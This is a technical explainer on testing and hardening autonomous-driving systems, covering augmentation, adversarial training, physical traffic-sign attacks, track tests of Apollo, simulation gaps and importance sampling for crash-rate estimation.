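The simplest remedy is data augmentation. During training, software alters some of the pictures, for example by adding snow, but leaves the labelled boxes unchanged because the cars are still in the same places. After training on many such pictures, the network relies less on details that snow would hide.

Xie and colleagues trained five detectors this way. The share that DETR3D retained rose from 71% to 85%, and BEVFormer's rose from 60% to 74%. In snow, BEVFormer's score doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Neither detector's score on clean images fell measurably, but PETR's fell from 0.455 to 0.426. With missing cameras, BEVFormer improved only from 0.315 to 0.327, because altering images does not supply the view a missing camera would have recorded.

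The same corruptions appeared in training and in the test, as with Tian and colleagues' artificial fog, so the gains probably overstate the improvement a driver would notice. Xie and colleagues advise against adding RoboBEV's corruptions to the training data before reporting a score on the benchmark.

They also replaced BEVDet's image-processing layers with those of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet. Training everything at once on augmented data gave a retained share of 81%, slightly below the original BEVDet's 82%. Freezing CLIP's weights to train only the new detection layers, and then training the whole network, raised the share to 84% and the clean score from 0.333 to 0.367.

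Newer methods add to these gains. *RayD3D* (2026) uses lidar during training to teach a camera detector about depth. This raised the retained share of a BEVDet trained on corrupted images from 75.8% to 80.9%. In *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, Chung, An and colleagues (2026) removed random weights from several copies of a detector, retrained the copies and averaged them into one network. This improved robustness by up to 33.8%, and the averaged network needs no extra computation while driving.

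### From synthetic snow to real weather

The nuScenes recordings include real night and rain, so Xie and colleagues could check whether augmentation helps outside the benchmark. FCOS3D, trained only on daytime images, scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Augmentation raised the night score by 46%, to 0.125, which was still two-thirds below the daytime score. For a detector trained on dry roads, augmentation raised the score in real rain from 0.320 to 0.330, compared with 0.385 on dry roads. In both cases, augmentation closed about a seventh of the gap.

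A benchmark can still be useful if it ranks networks in the right order. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for segmentation networks, which label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person. They measured each network on street scenes with 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a dataset of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly.

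| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but their results support this less well for individual conditions. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that synthetic fog leaves out much of what makes real fog difficult. The night result is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. RoboBEV has a separate darkness corruption and its detectors do a different task, so the figures do not transfer directly, but they are a reason to distrust the 93% that DETR3D retained in synthetic fog as a guide to real fog. A high correlation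 also does not show how much performance networks will lose in real weather.

Other methods have also done less well at night. *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) introduced a way of choosing how strongly to alter training images. The method beat competing ones on ACDC in fog, rain and snow, but not at night. Developers therefore still need recordings from the conditions in their ODD, at least to check how well augmentation has worked.

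### Training against the worst case

Augmentation draws alterations at random, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful one. Adversarial training prepares a network for this by running such a search during training. Its aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here x is a picture, y is the right answer, θ is the network's weights and f is its output. The loss L measures how wrong the output is. The alteration δ may change each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful allowed alteration of each picture, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to keep that loss low on average.

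In practice, an algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It calculates for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the loss.
2. It changes each pixel slightly in the harmful direction and trims any total change larger than ε.
3. It repeats the first two steps, often about five times.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

If a network computes the score 3a − 2b from two pixels a and b, and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1, the worst alteration raises a and lowers b, which changes the score by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With weights of 1 and −1, the worst change would be only 0.2. But the second network also responds less to real differences between pictures, so making a network more robust can reduce its accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training is also slow, because each adjustment of the weights requires several extra passes through the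 network. The search may also miss the worst alteration, so good results against it do not prove that the network is robust.

### UniAD and VAD under attack

It is harder to choose what to attack in an end-to-end model. UniAD, for example, has jointly trained parts that track road users, draw a map, predict motion and which space will be occupied, and plan a path. Noise that damages the map may hardly affect the path. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented MA²T, which they described as the first adversarial training for such models.

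The method adds noise to the images and to the signals between the model's parts. It chooses all the noise to increase a single weighted sum of the parts' losses. Every 100 batches, it adjusts the weights in that sum according to how fast each part's loss is changing, so that no part dominates the training. Zhang and colleagues shortened the training by starting from trained models, but they still ran three passes through the data, each of which took a day for UniAD.

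They applied the method to UniAD and to VAD, a second end-to-end model. The main tests used nuScenes recordings in open loop, with perception included, and measured the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. In the table, "ordinary adversarial training" is the average result of four older methods.

| Model and test | Original | Ordinary adversarial training | MA²T |
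|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, clean images | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| UniAD, single-step attack | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| UniAD, strongest standard attack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 |
| VAD, clean images | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| VAD, single-step attack | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| VAD, strongest standard attack | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

MA²T clearly worked for UniAD, cutting its error under the strongest standard attack by 0.77 metres, though error on clean images rose by 0.20 metres. Error on images with natural corruptions such as snow and frost also fell by an average of 0.15 metres. An attack aimed specifically at the planner remained serious. MA²T reduced its effect by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies that an error of about 2.5 metres remained.

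Adversarial training raised VAD's error on clean images by 0.35 metres and lowered its error under the strongest attack by 0.11 metres, a larger loss and a smaller gain than UniAD's. Judged by average error alone, the training would help VAD only if the car were under attack more than three-quarters of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for UniAD. This calculation is crude, since one attack that causes a crash matters more than many small deviations. Oddly, VAD's error after training was lower under the single-step attack (0.94 metres) than on clean images (1.08 metres). An attack should make driving worse, so either the attack hardly affected VAD's planner or one of the figures is wrong.

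Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a fixed pattern of noise added to the camera images. The attack lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.4 to 37.9, and the version trained with MA²T scored 38.9 under attack. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The trained VAD's score under attack is 35.4 in the results table but 26.9 in the text, so MA²T recovered either about 80% of the loss or about 10%. Zhang and colleagues did not report how the trained models drive in CARLA without an attack, so we don't know whether the training made ordinary driving worse. The original models drove badly even without an attack, and UniAD completed only 4% of its merges.

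Closed-loop scores need checking too. Zhang and colleagues connected the models to CARLA with software from Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A reader could easily mistake the score for a measure of smooth driving, but MA²T's results do not use it.

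### Attacking with traffic instead of pixels

Newer work keeps the idea of training on the worst case but changes what other road users do. This makes the threat more realistic, since a car will meet a bad cut-in far more often than computed noise. The best closed-loop results come from *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), which generates dangerous scenes aimed at the weaknesses of one particular planner and then trains that planner on them. The tests used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that produces camera images, so they included perception. These are the collision rates:

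| Training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Examples of recovering from errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Dangerous scenes written as rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Dangerous scenes aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous scenes aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Aiming at the planner made the difference for DiffusionDrive, which hardly improved with any other data. Head-on conflicts remained the hardest for both planners.

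A similar method had mixed results in *CriticalScenes* (2026). Training on generated scenes cut SparseDrive's closed-loop collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD improved far more in the open-loop test, where its path error three seconds ahead on the generated scenes fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. It had learned to reproduce the reference paths but not to avoid most collisions. Ul Haq and colleagues found the same gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in simpler steering networks.

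Another line of work adjusts the network while the car is driving. Fang, Cui and colleagues (*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, 2026) update about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million weights after each frame. The updates aim to make detections more confident and bring an earlier prediction of the car's position closer to where the car actually went. If an update doesn't improve that prediction, the software reverses it. Under heavy image noise, the method recovered 29.5% of the lost path accuracy and eliminated 34.8% of the added collisions. It took about 47 milliseconds per frame.

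Most of these results come from recordings, which probably overstate how well the method works. In a recording, a human drove the car, so its position gives the network an example of good driving. In closed loop, the car follows the network's own plan, so following a bad plan accurately would seem to confirm it. Fang and colleagues describe one closed-loop run in which the adapted UniAD avoided a collision that the original had. The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. With position errors of 4 metres and heading errors of 10 degrees, it recovered none of the path accuracy.

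### Sign recognition in cars on sale

All of these experiments used research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether attacks that work on such models also work on commercial systems. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent-model cars made by popular brands and drove them at 5 miles an hour past altered stop and speed-limit signs in an empty rooftop car park. The test covered the whole recognition system, from camera to dashboard display, but not braking or steering.

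The signs were made with three published attack methods. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack designed on one model was tried on another. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. The other two, which both used stop signs and the same car, worked in all three attempts. One of them used a method that had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper. The laboratory results therefore overstated the danger for most of the cars but understated it for one.

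The cars' memory of signs is a likely reason for the low overall rate. Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment until the car has passed. If an attack works on 95% of images and the car takes 20 independent images, the chance that the car misses the sign in all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A test that scores each image separately would report 95%. Real images are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but it would still be lower than 95%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

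The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, because a single mistaken detection is enough for the car to store it.

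## Apollo and the hesitating pedestrian: from simulated scenarios to a test track

Most of the sign attacks that worked on research models had no effect on the cars that Wang and colleagues drove. Crashes found in simulation may not carry over to real cars either, since they may come from a defect in the simulator rather than a fault in the driving stack. One way to check is to stage the same situation on a closed track.

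In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's modular driving stack. They searched in simulation for situations in which Apollo came too close to a pedestrian, then repeated some of them with a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Both the simulated and the real tests were closed-loop and included perception, with Apollo's detection networks processing simulated lidar points in simulation and real ones on the track.

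### A scenario written as a program

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The pedestrian stops partway, then walks on. The pause makes the situation difficult because the car has to determine whether the pedestrian is giving way.

Fremont and colleagues described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. A scene is one arrangement of cars, people and other objects. For example, a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic might specify how the gaps between cars vary and allow any three-lane city road as the location. Each run of the program samples one scene that fits the description.

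For the hesitating pedestrian, the researchers fixed the starting positions, the line of the crossing and a walking speed of 1 metre per second. Three parameters varied:

| Parameter | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between the car moving off and the pedestrian starting to walk | 7 to 15 s | 10.54 s |
| Distance walked before hesitating | 4 to 7 m | 4.50 m |
| Length of the hesitation | 1 to 3 s | 2.67 s |

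In the example, the pedestrian starts walking after 10.54 seconds, stops at 15.04 seconds and walks on at 17.71 seconds. Every value in a range is equally likely to be drawn. This assumption is convenient but isn't based on how pedestrians behave, so the share of draws with a bad outcome does not estimate how often Apollo would fail in traffic.

Scenario languages differ in how much they leave for the software to fill in. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of abstraction. A functional scenario describes events in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates in front of a turning car". An abstract scenario states the same events and relations formally, a logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value. The Scenic program is a logical scenario with probabilities added. RoadLogic starts from more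 abstract descriptions written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a newer language in which an engineer can state that one car overtakes another without specifying either car's path. A logic solver and a motion planner then work out movements that fit the description.

### From a requirement to a margin

The search also needs a precise definition of failure. Fremont and colleagues wrote theirs in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time:

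G (dist > 2.5 m)

Here dist is the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and G ("globally") means at every moment of the run. The logic has other operators, such as F, which with a time window of 0 to 2 seconds means "at some moment in the next two seconds".

Each requirement also has a margin, written ρ, that measures how comfortably a run satisfies it. The margin follows from a few rules:

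- For a comparison such as dist > 2.5, the margin at each moment is dist − 2.5.
- G takes the smallest margin over the run, because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement.
- F takes the largest margin in its window, because one good moment is enough.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

Suppose the distance over five seconds is 9.0, 6.2, 3.1, 2.2 and 4.0 metres. The smallest value is 2.2, so ρ = −0.3 and the car has broken the requirement. A second requirement is that the car slows below 3 metres per second within two seconds, and its speed falls from 6 to 4 to 2. The margins are −3, −1 and +1. The largest is +1, so ρ = +1 and the car has met this requirement. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller value of ρ, −0.3. This compares metres with metres per second, so engineers combining requirements must choose a sensible scale for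 each.

Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so the 2.5-metre limit leaves 0.4 metres in front of the car but 1.55 metres beside it. As a result, ρ does not reliably rank runs by danger. The only collision on the track had a ρ of −0.44, while another run reached −0.92 without the car touching the pedestrian.

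### The search in simulation

The simulated tests took place in a detailed copy of part of GoMentum. The team drove around the site recording lidar points and images, then turned them into a three-dimensional model for LGSVL, an open-source simulator from LG Electronics.

VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, ran the search. It drew values for the three parameters, ran the simulation, calculated ρ and recorded the values in a table of safe tests or a table of failures. VerifAI can also use earlier margins to decide what to try next. In this experiment it drew from the Scenic distribution, so ρ apparently served to sort the tests rather than to guide the search. (Volvo Cars engineers have assessed several other search methods.)

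About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests (2%) broke the requirement. At that rate, seven tests drawn at random would have an 87% chance of including no failures (0.98⁷), and 150 would have a 5% chance. Random sampling was therefore adequate here, but it would be slow to find a fault that appears in one test out of a million.

Most of the failures clustered at fairly short delays and short walks. The team left out others that occurred at long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. They chose seven cases for the track: two that failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three that passed but lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two that passed and were surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2).

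### Twenty-three runs with a real car

On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start automatically when the car reached a certain distance, and estimating that distance by eye was inaccurate. The team therefore rewrote the scenario to release the dummy after a delay. Someone started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand at zero.

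About eight people took half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment, and another half day to complete around 25 runs. Including setup, each run took about two and a half person-hours, though most runs lasted less than 15 minutes.

| Case | Delay (s) | Walk (m) | Hesitation (s) | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
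| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

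The car broke the requirement in 5 of the 8 runs of F1 and F2 (62.5%), and in one of them it hit the dummy. It met the requirement in 14 of the 15 runs of the other cases (93.3%).

These percentages come from very few runs. The exact 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to 99.8% for the second. For predicting how other simulated failures would turn out, even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent and all eight runs in the first group came from two cases. The simulation was still informative, since if the six unsafe runs had been distributed at random among the 23, the chance of five or more falling in F1 and F2 would be about 0.9%.

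*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, simulated failures that do not recur in reality, from false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality. By these definitions, Fremont and colleagues had three false alarms in eight runs and one case of false confidence in 15.

False confidence looks rare here, but it matters more than the two fractions suggest, because the simulated car passed 98% of the tests. If one in 15 of those passes became a failure on the track, and 62.5% of the simulated failures recurred there, about 84% of the track failures would come from tests the car had passed in simulation. One in 15 is probably too high, since the only such failure came from a case chosen because it was close to simulated failures. But the calculation shows why simulation can be a poor way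 to rule out danger even when it is good at finding dangerous tests to run.

That one failure also shows why it helps to check the results of similar tests. In simulation, the car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in M3 and 5.45 metres in S1, so a tester looking only at ρ would have judged M3 safer. The researchers classed M3 as marginal because similar tests had failed, and on the track the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy.

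### Why Apollo came too close

Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe track runs in Dreamview, a tool that displays what Apollo's perception, prediction and planning are doing. They hypothesized that the cause was perception in one run, prediction in another and planning in the other four.

In the perception failure, the car braked at first, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy stood still. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, which led to the collision. In the prediction failure, Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car and judged it safe to move forward. In the four planning failures, Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. Version 3.5 was the latest that the team's hardware supported, so the results do not describe later versions.

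The two unsafe track runs of F1 had different causes: perception failed in one and planning in the other. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated failure may have had either cause or another. This weakens the 62.5% as evidence that faults carry over from simulation to reality. If the simulated car failed because of its planner and the real car because it stopped detecting the dummy, fixing the planner would remove the simulated failure but might leave the real one.

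### Measuring the simulation gap

Some of the difference between simulation and track arose because a person released the dummy by hand and couldn't reproduce a delay of 10.54 seconds exactly. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues used the four track runs with accurate GPS recordings. They worked out from the recordings when the dummy had actually moved, then simulated each run five times with that timing.

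Comparing the real and simulated cars' positions at the same instant would exaggerate small delays. A car that follows exactly the right path two seconds late at 8 metres per second is always 16 metres from where it should be. The researchers therefore used the Skorokhod distance, which allows one recording to shift in time but counts the shift as an error:

D = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| )

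Here x is the real car's position and y is the simulated car's. The function r matches each moment t in one recording to a moment in the other, without changing the order of events. The first term is the largest time shift in seconds, and the second is the largest remaining distance between the cars in metres. For the late car, a shift of two seconds makes the paths coincide, so D is at most 2. One second counts as much as one metre, which is an arbitrary choice of units.

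The Skorokhod distance depends on the moment when two runs differ most. The researchers also calculated a normalised dynamic time warping distance, which averages the difference over the whole path. Two paths that differ by 1 metre at a single point score almost 0, while two that differ by 1 metre everywhere score 1.

| Track run | Skorokhod, real to simulated | Skorokhod, between simulations | Average measure, real to simulated | Average measure, between simulations |
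|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

(The label "S3" must be a misprint, since the researchers tested no such case.)

In every row, the real car's path differed more from the simulated paths than the simulated paths differed from one another, so random variation between simulations does not explain the whole gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position in simulation, so the team moved the starting point slightly. Other possible causes of the gap were a sparser lidar point cloud and the different computers that ran Apollo in the two settings.

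A small enough Skorokhod distance, D, would allow engineers to transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality. Suppose they could prove that D never exceeds some value δ, and that the pedestrian makes the same movements at the same times in both settings, never faster than 1 metre per second. The real car could then be up to δ metres from the matching simulated position. The match could be up to δ seconds early or late, and in that time the pedestrian can walk another δ metres. So if the simulated car always stayed more than 2.5 + 2δ metres from the pedestrian, the real car would always stay more than 2.5 metres away. With δ = 5, the simulated car would have to stay more than 12.5 metres away, and with δ = 10.88 more than 24 metres. In each of the seven chosen cases, it came within 6 metres. Four measurements also cannot prove an upper limit on D for all other runs. Fremont and colleagues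 concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

### When the same test gives different results

The variation between identical simulations was surprising because the LGSVL simulator is deterministic. Fremont and colleagues concluded that it came from either Apollo or its connection to the simulator, but could not tell which.

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, later traced the source more closely. They found that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware always produce the same output from the same input, but their inputs vary from run to run. Apollo's modules run at the same time and exchange messages, and the planner uses the latest message of each kind. If a prediction about a pedestrian arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous prediction and may choose a different path. The car's new position changes everything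 it senses afterwards.

In one scenario, Apollo stopped behind another car in 16 of 20 simulations and collided with it in the other four. Across 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, 187 scenarios involving collisions had a different outcome when repeated. DeFT records the messages during a simulation, reconstructs the planner's exact input at each step and runs the planner alone on it. This reproduced all 658 collision failures in the study and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. DeFT helps engineers repair the planner, but it cannot show how often the whole stack would fail.

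The variation can be much larger in other setups. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios in the CARLA simulator with an end-to-end model called TransFuser++. Results differed between runs of the same scenario in 43.6% of the scenarios. The requirement to avoid collisions with other vehicles was among those most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results. The two simulators ran different driving models and different scenarios, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the simulator.

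Such variation also interferes with falsification, because a search that keeps the tests with the smallest margins may keep one because of a chance delay rather than a difficult situation. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied this problem in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using two simulators and five test setups, and found that inconsistent results were common.

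One remedy is to repeat each test and compare failure rates instead of single results. If Apollo failed a scenario 20% of the time both in simulation and on the track, four track runs would all be safe 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Fremont and colleagues chose each case based on one simulation, so some of their three false alarms may have been due to chance rather than a difference between simulation and track.

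*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and prioritizing tests that have the same outcome in all of them. This should filter out failures that depend on a quirk of one simulator. But several simulators can have the same flaw, and Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that matching results across simulators do not establish that a real car would behave the same way.

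### Later comparisons with real vehicles

Direct comparisons of simulated and real failures are still uncommon. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the simulation gap, 76 of which used full-size vehicles. Only eight of the 235 reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over. Most of the others measured things that may not affect the outcome, such as image realism or speed differences. The reviewers call for matched simulated and real runs with a full count of agreements and disagreements, and for separate results on borderline cases, where a small difference in timing can turn a pass into a failure.

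*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives the clearest picture of what causes the disagreements. The study used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles and tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end model that steered from camera images, and the other was a modular stack that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. The study compared real runs with three alternatives: ordinary simulation, runs in which the real car moved but received entirely simulated sensor data, and mixed-reality runs in which software inserted simulated obstacles into the real sensor data, so the perception system had to find them.

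| Failed runs | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
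| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Simulation gave five false alarms for the end-to-end model on the hard course and missed every real failure of either system. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row.

The researchers then gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, bypassing perception. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, and the average gap between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Perception had therefore caused the real failures, and the simulated sensor data had not revealed the problem. The simulator's model of the car's movement underestimated the radius of left turns by 45%, but that error affected the outcome less. The car was slow, the obstacles did not move and each row of the table contains at most eight runs, so the results do not give error rates for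 full-size cars.

In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study covering several companies, engineers said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. One added that a network can behave differently after engineers compress and convert it to run on the car's computer. In that case, even a perfect simulator would give misleading results if it ran the original network.

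Official testing also has this limitation. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, requires physical checks of the simulation but allows idealised perception. A car can therefore pass without showing that its sensors and networks would detect a pedestrian.

The same limitation applies to a recent test with a full-size car at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the car, running Autoware, drove several laps among virtual traffic and had a variety of virtual crashes, consistent with those in simulation. This supports the simulator's model of how the planner and the car behave. But the researchers bypassed perception and sent Autoware the exact positions of the virtual cars. The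 test therefore could not have revealed the kind of failure that began when Apollo's perception lost track of the dummy and led the car to hit it.

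## Autoware among simulated drivers: estimating a crash rate with fewer tests

Fremont and colleagues found situations in which Apollo came too close to a pedestrian, but they did not estimate how often this would happen in traffic. To estimate a crash rate, simulated road users have to behave dangerously about as often as real ones. Crashes are then so rare that almost all the simulated driving is uneventful.

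A group at the University of Michigan found a way to skip most of that driving. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) made a few simulated drivers more dangerous at chosen moments, then corrected the crash rate for the change. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control how dangerous the simulated drivers were and tried the method on a real car running Autoware. All the tests were closed-loop, in simulation or mixed reality, and none covered perception.

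### What plain sampling costs

In the basic 2023 experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. The car under test was controlled by a driving model called AV-I, not a full driving stack. Among ordinary simulated drivers, it crashed about once in 6.3 million tests (1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test).

Let p be the crash rate and n the number of tests. The standard error of the estimated rate is about √(p/n), and a 90% confidence interval extends z = 1.645 standard errors to each side. Dividing that distance by p gives the relative half-width, z/√(np). Feng and colleagues required a relative half-width of 0.3, which means that an estimate of 10 crashes per million tests would have an interval from 7 to 13. Solving for n gives

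n = z² / (0.3² × p) = 1.645² / (0.09 × 1.58 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸.

When the crash rate p is small, the tester has to run enough tests n to expect about 30 crashes (np ≈ 30). For AV-I, that takes 190 million tests, or about 47 million miles, and a retrained network would need a new estimate. In the 2021 study, plain sampling took 19 hours on 500 processor cores for one simple driving model and 65 hours for another. A full driving stack needs far more computing per mile than either model.

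### Drivers made from recordings

The simulated drivers were based on data from two Michigan projects that recorded ordinary people driving. One covered 34.9 million miles of travel by 2,842 vehicles, some with cameras and other recording equipment. The other had 108 people drive 16 instrumented Hondas.

For the 2021 study, the researchers kept only highway driving on dry roads in daylight and sorted it into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes with one car alongside. They reduced a driver's options to 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, and 31 levels of braking or acceleration. The traffic model is essentially a table of how often drivers took each action in each situation, and each simulated car draws an action from it at every step. If 2% of drivers at a certain speed and distance behind another car braked gently, a simulated driver in the same position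 has a 2% chance of doing so.

The researchers simulated about 20,000 kilometres of this traffic and found that speeds and gaps between cars closely matched the recordings. Two standard models of driver behaviour, whose settings were fitted to other data, produced much less natural-looking distributions.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one test out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in one in ten of those tests and in no others. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000, and plain sampling would need about 3 million tests to measure it to within 30%.

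A tester can instead make the driver cut in during half of the tests. Out of 1,000 tests, about 500 then include a cut-in and 50 end in a crash. This raw rate of 5% is far too high, because cutting in has become 5,000 times as common. To correct for that, the tester counts each crash as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000.

The answer is right, and fewer than 600 tests are enough for the same precision.

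Let x be everything the other drivers do in one test, P(x) its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Each crash has weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x), called the likelihood ratio, and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. The estimate is correct on average if every crash that can happen in ordinary traffic can also happen in the altered traffic.

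The estimate becomes unreliable when a tester alters many actions in one test, because the test's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose each altered action has a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. The variance of the weights is about 0.2 with 20 such actions, which is harmless, but about 21,000 with 1,000 actions. A typical test then has a weight below 0.01, while a few tests with enormous weights dominate the estimate. Eight cars that each choose an action every tenth of a second make 1,000 choices in under 13 seconds.

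### Changing one driver at a time

In 2021, Feng and colleagues solved this by leaving almost all the traffic unchanged. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles, so at each step their software looks for the single car that poses the greatest danger. For every action a nearby car could take, it multiplies the probability of that action in ordinary traffic by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. It then adds up the products for each car and chooses the car with the highest total. If no car poses a danger, the software leaves all the traffic unchanged.

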